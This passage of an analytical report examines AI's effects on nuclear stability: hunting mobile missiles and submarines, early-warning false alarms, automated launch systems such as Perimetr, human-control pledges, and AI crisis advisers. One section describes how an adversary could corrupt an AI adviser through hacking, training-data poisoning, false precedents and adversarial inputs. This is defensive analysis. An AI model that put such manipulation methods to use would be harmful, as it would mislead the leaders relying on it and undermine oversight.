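But the proposal does little about submarines, whose missiles can arrive in ten minutes and whose positions no navy will reveal. Aircraft and ships can also move into range during a crisis, which is when the limit would matter most. The United States also moved away from such limits in 2019, when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

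### Lieber and Press's case for the finders

Lieber and Press made a broader claim than RAND's researchers. They argued that accurate weapons had made silos vulnerable, that modern sensors were making concealment less reliable, and that a disarming strike was becoming possible again. Cold War sensors took occasional snapshots, while newer ones could watch an area continuously and send back data in real time. There were also many more kinds, including drones, underwater vehicles, unattended ground sensors and cyber espionage.

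Lieber and Press also thought accuracy would make a first strike more tempting. In the past, one nuclear explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead arriving at the same target, so planners could not simply send several. Lieber and Press argued that this problem disappears when every warhead that arrives hits its target, because a second is needed only if the first fails in flight. Accurate weapons can also be less powerful. A small warhead that explodes high enough above a silo can destroy it without causing much fallout, so an attacker might expect to kill far fewer civilians.

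Their evidence for finding hidden weapons was weaker than their evidence on accuracy. For mobile missiles, they analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. As Ludvik points out, they conceded in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Russia has about 140 times the area of North Korea. For submarines, because newer data were secret, they used data on how well the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines in the Cold War, which cannot show how vulnerable today's submarines are.

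Other critics objected that the analysis did not account for what the defender would do. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that Lieber and Press assumed attackers would have full use of their sensors and face no countermeasures. In a war both assumptions could fail, since the defender would jam sensors, attack satellites and move its launchers under cover. The paper adds that an attacker who finds a launcher must still hit it before it fires or hides again. A letter to the American Physical Society (APS) similarly complained that Lieber and Press had not compared the prospects of hiders and seekers, and so had not shown that seekers would gain the advantage. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, argued that there was no technically valid basis for applying the claim to American missile submarines.

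The claim is therefore strongest for small nuclear powers facing a much stronger enemy. Ludvik accepts that their weapons are becoming easier to find, but notes that this is hardly new for them. Stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers in several past crises, and none went through with it. He attributes this restraint mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. A technical opportunity to strike is evidently not enough to make a state do so, although there have been few such crises.

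### Why more data may not lift the fog of war

Predictions that technology will expose everything on the battlefield have a long record of failure. After American-led forces defeated Iraq in 1991 with precision weapons and advanced sensors, many officers thought a revolution in warfare was near. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Yet during the 1991 war, coalition aircraft had hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with little or no confirmed success.

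AI revived the prediction that hidden missiles could be found. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken suggested that deep learning would finally make this possible by fusing data from many kinds of sensors, though he also described mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them as evolving in response to each other. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, worried in 2021 that widespread sensors and data analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable.

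Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, later came to a different view. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that more data will not solve the problem, however powerful computers become. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

One problem with using AI to find hidden missiles and submarines is that the data can be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. To interpret doubtful data, an analyst or a program needs a theory of which data to ignore, and that theory cannot come from the same data.

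The other is computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a satellite photographs ten trucks, then photographs ten trucks again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set with the second. With 20 trucks, there are more than two billion billion. Computer scientists have fast methods for matching two photographs, but they know of none that is fast in every case for three or more. Extra sensors rule out some wrong answers but also add to the work, and the answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

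Lin praises the book but explains why the complexity argument is inconclusive. The argument applies to the worst possible cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. But an approximate answer may miss a few launchers, which is a problem for an attacker planning a disarming strike. A defender can also try to create the hard cases on purpose.

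### Machines for hiding

Defenders can also use AI to hide their forces. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. Such a program could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the movements of real vehicles so that the enemy's data become misleading or make no sense. It could use generative adversarial networks, which came up at RAND's second workshop, to imitate the signals real launchers give off.

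A state hiding its weapons has an advantage over one searching for them because it knows where they are and which are decoys. It can study its own launchers in detail and test its deceptions against simulated sensors, while the searcher has to learn from whatever the hider lets it observe. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can keep these scarce or mix fakes in with them. Lin adds that it would be absurd to expect a nuclear-armed state to do nothing while its deterrent became vulnerable. When radar exposed bombers, for example, air forces flew lower and used jamming and chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar.

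RAND has since taken up the idea. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and colleagues recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. According to a ScienceBlog news article on the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they think the fog of war might even thicken. They give the same mathematical reason as Geist and use the same term, "fog of war machines", so the report adds little independent support for his argument.

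There is better evidence that armed forces are preparing to fool AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's systems. This training shows that China takes deception seriously, but it doesn't prove that the tricks would work against a capable enemy.

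Others expect AI to help both the side searching for weapons and the side hiding them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) describes AI as excellent at spotting objects against a cluttered background but easy to fool. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects it to make hiding harder and decoys more valuable. These views are compatible with Geist's. A launcher in the open will be easier to find, and a state that relies on old methods of concealment could lose more of its force than it expects.

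Better hiding would not necessarily make nuclear rivals feel safe, either. Geist and Blumenthal expected a "more jittery world" in which neither side could judge the military balance, because each would know that the other was hiding something. Deception would also hinder arms control, since even if a state opened its bases to inspectors, its rivals could suspect it of staging what the inspectors saw. Decoys also do not protect a launcher that is hit.

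### Submarines

Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better signal processing, because submarines keep getting quieter.

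Software cannot fully make up for a quieter target, because a system sensitive enough to detect faint sounds will also raise more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides 20 million square kilometres of ocean into squares of 100 square kilometres, and its system wrongly reports a submarine in one in a thousand squares. Each sweep would produce 200 false contacts, far more than the missile submarines any country has at sea.

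Some researchers have nevertheless expected the sea to become transparent. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study looking ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Asia Times described two more recent ideas for detecting submarines. Quantum magnetometers, which detect very faint magnetic fields, might in theory sense a steel hull tens of kilometres away. Undersea internet cables might work as microphones, because passing pressure waves slightly strain the fibres inside.

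Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested such claims most directly. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that feature most in the debate and found that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar, could improve detection. He considered the improvement evolutionary and a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

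More sensitive magnetic sensors may disappoint, partly because a submarine's magnetic field weakens, at long range, with the cube of the distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive can therefore detect a submarine only ten times further away, and even that assumes no interference from the magnetic noise of the sea and the earth. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* is more optimistic than Sanchez about undersea search, but it too expects quantum sensors to help direct existing search systems rather than end stealth in a single breakthrough.

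Sanchez relied on unclassified research, so he could not rule out a secret breakthrough. His conclusion also applies to submarines that are hard to find now, and some are harder to find than others. Stefanick explains that American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and they have to set out from ports close to American allies. Both countries therefore keep them in "bastions", waters near home that ships, aircraft and mines can defend.

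Stefanick expects new technology to help these defenders more than the hunters, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than across a distant ocean. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. China's programme partly fits this expectation. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space. It could protect Chinese submarines by exposing the American attack submarines that hunt them, but China plans to extend it to more distant seas.

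Finding one submarine can be dangerous even if finding the whole fleet is impossible. In a conventional war, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might threaten missile submarines in the same waters. Barry Posen feared this kind of escalation in the 1980s, and modest improvements in sonar could make it more likely.

### Mobile launchers in peacetime

The debate over mobile launchers is less about new sensors than about whether the launchers are out on the road. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), a long essay on a personal blog, points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. An attacker who achieved complete surprise would already know where most of them were and would not need AI to track them.

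Pimpale thinks that large numbers of cheap satellites and AI image analysis could locate most of the launchers even if they had dispersed. He expects AI to make such systems affordable, perhaps in the mid-2030s, by doing much of the research and design. Davis points out that a few surviving missiles could still cause a catastrophe, but Pimpale answers that the attacker could shoot them down. This would take thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success.

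AI has taken over programming faster than Pimpale assumed, but the satellites and interceptors still have to be built, launched and tested. He accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up this work. A rival would have years to notice a constellation of 100,000 interceptors. Pimpale also concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, though he expects an attacker with better AI to adapt faster. The essay describes what might become possible if several difficult programmes all succeeded, and is not evidence that any state can track a dispersed force now.

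The paper's point about launchers in garrison matters sooner. A state that fears a surprise attack can send its launchers out on patrol, where they are much harder to hit. In a crisis, however, its rival may see this as preparation for a strike. The state could instead keep the launchers in garrison and plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack, but then its safety would depend on its warning system being right.

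## AI in early warning and automated launch

Under a policy that strategists call launch under attack, a state fires its missiles while an enemy attack is under way, before the attack can destroy them. In 2020 only Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues. The policy protects missiles that cannot be hidden, but it gives leaders very little time to decide whether a warning is real. The RAND and SIPRI studies examined whether AI would make such warnings more trustworthy, and whether a state might one day let a machine act on them.

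### From sensor to launch order

The sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use make up its nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In a missile attack the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars later pick up the missiles in flight.
2. Computers combine the signals, discard irrelevant objects and estimate where the missiles will land.
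3. Duty officers judge whether the attack is real and alert their superiors.
4. The national leader consults military commanders and decides whether to retaliate.
5. Officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews, who launch.

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take only ten minutes. All five steps have to fit into that time.

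Boulanin and colleagues expected machine learning to be used mainly in the first two steps, where it would give leaders more time. A surveillance drone could recognize an unusual movement of troops or weapons by itself instead of sending everything to an analyst. A program could also search large collections of intelligence for signs that a rival was preparing a nuclear strike.

They also saw uses in the fifth step. Drones that stay in the air for long periods could relay orders if satellites failed, and machine learning could help protect the network from jamming and cyberattack. But the same techniques could produce a convincing fake audio or video order that tricked crews into launching or ignoring an attack.

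### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early-warning systems had a poor record during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Senior officers held an emergency conference while missile crews received a preliminary warning and the whole North American interceptor force went on alert. The officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. A software simulation of a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display.

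On 3 June 1980 a single failed computer chip caused the American system to report another Soviet attack, with a missile count that kept changing. Missile and bomber crews went on alert until the raw data again showed no attack.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss. At about half past midnight, a satellite error caused the warning system Oko to report five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the supervising officer, cross-checked other intelligence with his team, but they could not establish whether the alarm was false. Petrov reported it as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical limits and did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

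In both American cases the sensors were working and the fault lay somewhere between them and the screen, so officers could recognize the false alarm by checking the raw data. Petrov couldn't do this because the error began with the satellite, so he relied on his idea of what an American first strike would look like. A program can apply that test only if its designers thought of it or the program happened to learn it from its training examples. The test is also less safe than it looks in hindsight, because a state whose rival has a small arsenal or plans limited strikes cannot dismiss a warning of five missiles so easily.

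Boulanin and colleagues concluded that in several cases machine errors could have led to nuclear use if people had not intervened. These cases show that people can catch such errors, but they are weak evidence of how reliably people do so, because the only alarms available for study are those that did not end in war.

### Why an accurate detector still raises mostly false alarms

Better sensors reduce this problem but do not remove it, because real attacks are rare. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

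Suppose a satellite system examines 100,000 flashes of heat a year, from space launches, missile tests, fires and sunlit clouds. It wrongly reports an attack for one harmless flash in a thousand and misses one real attack in a thousand, and a real attack comes once a century. Over that century the system will examine ten million flashes, almost certainly detect the attack, and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly two a week. Only about one alarm in 10,000 will therefore be real, even though the system classifies 99.9 per cent of flashes correctly.

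The general formula is:

chance that an alarm is real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

p is the share of flashes that are attacks (one in ten million), s is the share of attacks that the system detects (0.999), and f is the share of harmless flashes that set off an alarm (0.001). When p is this small, false alarms outnumber real ones unless f is even smaller.

One remedy is to require confirmation from other sensors. The table assumes that each additional sensor is as accurate as the first and that an alarm counts only if all of them agree.

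| Warning system | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Three sensors with unrelated errors | 0.01 | 99 in 100 |
| Three sensors with some shared errors | 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, each new sensor repeats one in ten of the false alarms that reach it, which is enough to undo most of the benefit. Programs trained on the same simulated attacks could easily share errors in this way, even if one processed satellite data and another processed radar. Requiring agreement also lets an enemy suppress the alarm by blinding one sensor.

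The probability of an attack, p, changes with politics. If a crisis made an attack a thousand times more likely, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about one time in 11. The alarm would still probably be false, though leaders would be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime.

### Whether AI would make warnings more reliable

Launch under attack, like automatic retaliation, discourages a surprise strike but leaves a state exposed to malfunctions such as the one in 1983. Geist and Lohn thought AI might ease this trade-off by making warning more reliable.

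They also described a more hopeful chain of events. If better intelligence made it hard to prepare an attack in secret, America's allies would feel safer, the United States could reduce its arsenal, and its rivals would have less to fear. This would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions, and justified confidence in the technology. Nuclear rivals rarely meet the first two conditions.

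Some of the technical work has since begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. Still others could spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor, which might have helped in 1980.

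It is less clear that better warning would reduce states' reliance on launch under attack. Leaders who trusted their sensors might feel able to wait for confirmation, but they might also decide that the policy had become safe enough to keep. Better sensors also wouldn't remove the fear that leads states to adopt it. Russia once planned to abandon large silo-based missiles and depend on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn thought that Russia had changed course because it worried about American threats to the mobile missiles, and that its new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, amounted to a launch-under-attack posture. A Sarmat in its silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without a defence system that forced incoming warheads to explode a short distance away.

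Geist and Lohn also warned that a state that believed it could predict how far its rival would escalate might take risks that uncertainty would otherwise have discouraged.

The main technical objection to AI in early warning is that it would be brittle, meaning that it could fail badly when events did not resemble its training data. Engineers have real data on what a launch looks like, because countries often test missiles and launch satellites, but they have none on how a nuclear attack would begin. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that judging whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations and wargames could fill part of this gap. However, a program trained on them would reflect its designers' guesses about how a war starts.

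An enemy could also exploit the program. Geist and Lohn imagined an attacker finding a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would classify as safe even as the missiles approached. Someone else might feed in false data to set off an alarm. Participants in SIPRI's workshops worried that when a complicated system failed, its operators would struggle to tell a malfunction from deliberate deception.

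The participants in Stockholm and New York discussed a modern version of the Petrov incident, in which a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond. Some feared automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Officers would place more trust in a system with a better record than its predecessors, and one in Petrov's position might not question its warning. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert had learned to demand confirmation from several systems before authorizing a launch. With machine learning, this would mean using several programs with different algorithms and training data.

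The Russian expert's argument is mathematically sound, provided that the systems' errors are unrelated and there is time to consult them all. Other participants doubted that every state would take such care. They often mentioned North Korea, which might adopt immature technology because it felt insecure. In 2020, however, North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems and no nuclear weapons deployed for immediate use, so a Petrov incident there seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis or a war. One expert wanted states to keep the people who run warning systems separate from those who can authorize a launch.

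### Doomsday machines, Dead Hand and Perimetr

A state could also remove people from the decision entirely. In the late 1950s the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined "doomsday machines", computers that would detect an intolerable provocation and retaliate automatically. Kahn meant this as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy, but novelists and film-makers adopted the idea.

The Soviet Union came closest to building a fully automatic launch system. Its leaders feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. In Geist and Lohn's account, the Dead Hand was a fully automatic system that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the political leadership, but Soviet leaders rejected it in favour of Perimetr. Boulanin and colleagues use both names for the same semi-automatic system, as do many Western writers.

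The Soviet Union deployed Perimetr in 1985. It followed a simple rule with three conditions:

- Someone had switched the system on.
- A nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
- The system had no communications link to the General Staff's war room.

Perimetr used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect the explosion. If the link still worked, the system did nothing, on the assumption that people who could order an attack were still alive. If all three conditions held, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. None of this required machine learning. Perimetr moved the decision from the head of state to a much more junior officer, who might know little except what the system reported.

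Perimetr may also have made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and Boulanin and colleagues report that this was part of the system's purpose. Since Perimetr required a nuclear explosion, a false report of approaching missiles, like the one in 1983, would not have met its conditions.

The United States built no equivalent to Perimetr because it feared that a malfunction could cause a catastrophe. It did build rockets that could broadcast recorded launch orders if normal communications failed. Russian media have reported that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI, and Vladimir Putin has hinted that it might be active again. Boulanin and colleagues found no evidence to support Putin's hints and could not determine how much AI any upgrade involved.

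Both studies considered it unlikely that a major nuclear power would fully automate its launch decision. Geist and Lohn noted that American and Soviet leaders had closely guarded their control over that decision. They also argued that automatic retaliation was not a logical answer to hard strategic problems such as managing a crisis or coercing a rival.

Boulanin and colleagues added that a failure could be catastrophic, that machine learning was too unpredictable for such a critical task, and that nuclear-armed states seemed to agree that giving up human control would be morally wrong. A state that wanted more automation could in any case achieve it with hand-written rules.

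They did not rule it out, however. No treaty forbids it, and they could imagine North Korea being tempted to adopt it to deter a decapitation strike. In August 2019 two American experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called for the United States to build an automated system of its own. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving leaders too little time to respond.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

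Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, as the Soviet Union had. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have tested a more aggressive motive, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A state's threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the state's own destruction. An automatic system would launch despite that risk, so switching it on could work like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

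Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain for *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real.

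The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and whether Britain should join an attack that crossed it.

| Participants | Date | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
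| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament | October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz did not find that automation made Russia seem more threatening or increased support for military spending. They had expected both effects, which would have been disadvantages for Russia.

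The researchers used strong wording in the first experiment, telling participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two, which may be why the second gave a weaker result on support for crossing the line.

The results for members of Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the most puzzling. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia but no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

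An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also gives the politicians' answers to a vaguer threat from Putin. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after an explicit one and 39.1 per cent after an explicit, automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore made it more believable, but automating it as well had almost no further effect.

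These experiments are modest evidence against Geist and Lohn's view that automation does not help a state coerce a rival. The politicians saw both versions of the threat, which may have led them to answer consistently and hidden some of the difference. More importantly, the researchers told everyone that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, and software is hard to show to an enemy. The experiments also measured only how the threatened side reacts. Leaders might still refuse to automate the decision, for the reasons Geist and Lohn gave.

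Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. They returned to the subject in August 2026, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, and warned that states may be tempted to build them for coercion. SIPRI's researchers had considered automation mainly as a way for a frightened state to protect its ability to retaliate, but an ambitious state might also use it to coerce others.

### What states have promised

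Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have a similar policy. Congress also called for keeping a human in the loop in its 2025 defence authorization act, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

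On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty, and it covers less than the American policy of 2022. It applies to the decision but does not mention the information on which a leader bases it.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would do this. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

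The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was among those that abstained.

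Three of the opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had already promised human control. American opposition may stem partly from hostility to international rules on AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

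The pledges would not prevent everything that worried the think tanks. Perimetr could arguably satisfy a promise of human control, because an officer in a bunker makes the final decision. A president's order to launch could arguably satisfy it too, even if the president gave the order because an AI system had mistaken a cloud for a missile. The American, British and French pledges also cover actions critical to "informing" a decision, but each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

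*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball in Arms Control Today, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. States have not agreed on what it means or how to hold each other to it. Kimball proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the people in the loop more time to think.

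### NC3 modernization in late 2026

The United States is now modernizing its NC3, parts of which are very old. Its armed forces used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations until 2019, and in 2016 the Pentagon defended the system by saying it still worked. Adding new software to old equipment is slow, but each replacement is an opportunity to add AI.

Publicly known American work concerns sensors and data more than launch decisions. Existing early-warning systems detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine information from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections analysts might miss. Agahi, who describes the plans, thinks such tools could help operators dismiss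 false alarms but could also lead them to rely too heavily on the machine. Boulanin and colleagues expected something similar in 2020.

Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. Much less detail is public about China and Russia, so their progress is hard to judge.

Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, recommends that every nuclear-armed state carry out regular, independent reviews of how its nuclear systems might fail. Williams warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which may not be true of AI. She is also concerned about AI outside the warning and launch systems, because intelligence analysts, targeting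 staff and advisers are starting to use it. A leader who never uses AI directly may still depend on advice based on its output.

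## AI as an adviser to leaders in a crisis

In 2018 Geist and Lohn pointed out that AI could influence a nuclear decision through a decision-support system with no connection to the weapons. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would not prevent this, because it does not limit where the human gets advice. Computer simulations and data analysis already informed military decisions, so an AI adviser would extend an old practice.

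### From winning games to advising a president

Their argument has four steps:

1. AI beats people at games with clear rules, as AlphaGo did at Go.
2. AI moves on to games that look more like war. In 2018 DeepMind was working on the computer game StarCraft, in which players manage supplies and build bases as well as fight. Parts of real military wargames could follow by 2040.
3. Commanders who have seen AI win start to treat its suggestions as equal to those of human advisers, or better.
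4. Leaders carry that trust into a nuclear crisis, and the AI's advice shapes their decisions on going to war, escalating or launching.

The danger is that leaders will trust an AI's advice without good evidence that it is reliable. A program can practise Go millions of times, and each game has a clear winner, but a nuclear crisis has no clear winner and can't be practised that way. Winning wargames doesn't show that an AI would give good advice in a real crisis. Geist and Lohn also worried that people who let software choose their route to work, arrange their meetings and answer simple emails may come to trust it with much harder questions.

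Participants in RAND's workshops disagreed about whether leaders would ever take advice from an AI, and some thought it unrealistic to keep strategic nuclear advice strictly human. Opinion seemed to divide by age, which suggested that the people in charge by 2040 would be more comfortable with a machine's advice. Geist and Lohn, who reported on the workshops, presented the age difference only as an anecdote.

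Deferring to a program can be sensible. Suppose an officer working alone makes the right call 80 times in 100, and a program does so 95 times. If the officer always follows the program, errors fall from 20 to 5. But the 95 per cent figure comes from past cases. If a crisis is unlike those cases, or an enemy has tampered with the program, the figure no longer applies, and the officer may have no way of knowing.

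### How an enemy could corrupt the advice

In a nuclear crisis, the enemy wants the software advising a leader to fail, which isn't a concern when someone uses software to plan a journey. Geist and Lohn described three ways an enemy could interfere.

One risk is hacking, which threatens any computer system. An intruder could alter the AI's input data, its conclusions, or the text sent to the leader's screen. In the last case, the AI could reach a sound conclusion but the leader would read a different one. A government would guard such a system carefully, but its rivals would also try especially hard to break in.

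An enemy could also tamper with the training data. An insider or a hacker could replace some of it, or someone could plant false examples in public sources that developers later collect. A state could also mislead the AI without touching any data, by setting a false precedent. For example, it might hold large exercises near a border every spring and always send the troops home, until the AI learned to treat such movements as harmless.

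Finally, an enemy could feed misleading inputs to an AI that has finished its training. Researchers had shown that an attacker could make an image-recognition program give any label they wanted by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Misleading an AI adviser in a crisis would be harder, because the attacker might not know what information the AI used or what conclusions it could reach. The attacker might also have to move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a certain order. But such an attack does not require access to the AI, so a well-guarded system could still be vulnerable.

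Testing would help only against attacks that the testers thought of, a limit that Geist and Lohn acknowledged applies to all military systems. They also noted that a bad AI adviser is most dangerous when its own user overestimates it, whereas in the hunt for hidden missiles the danger comes from a rival who overestimates the AI.

Public sources matter more now than they did in 2018, because developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that state-controlled media shape the text available for training. They also found that when users write in the language of a country with tight press control, models give answers friendlier to its regime. The research did not concern military advice, but it shows that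 a government can influence a foreign model without hacking anything.

### How an AI adviser could make a crisis safer

Geist and Lohn also thought that an AI adviser could eventually make fewer mistakes than people. It would still be fallible, but if states developed it in peacetime, they could learn its limits before they had to depend on it.

In at least one case, people would have done better to trust the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

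Geist and Lohn's boldest suggestion was to share the algorithm with the adversary, which they called "radical transparency". If both sides knew what would lead the AI to recommend escalation, neither would cross the other's line by mistake. They recognized that the adversary could then do whatever it liked up to the line, and could also study the algorithm for ways to fool it. To address the second risk, they drew on cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy will get hold of a system and have tried to make it secure anyway. An AI that met this standard would be safer to share.

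Even a secure algorithm would reveal only what the adviser would recommend. The adversary could still miscalculate if the leader remained free to ignore the advice. If the leader had promised to follow it, the state would have come close to automating the decision, with all the dangers of automatic retaliation.

Commercial language models have created a lopsided version of this transparency. If a military staff uses a model that anyone can buy or download, a rival can put the same questions to it. League and Dawson expect that a state could better predict an adversary's decisions if it knew which models the adversary uses and for what. That would benefit whichever side studied the other's models more closely, but would not necessarily reassure either side.

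### Whether people trust the machine too much

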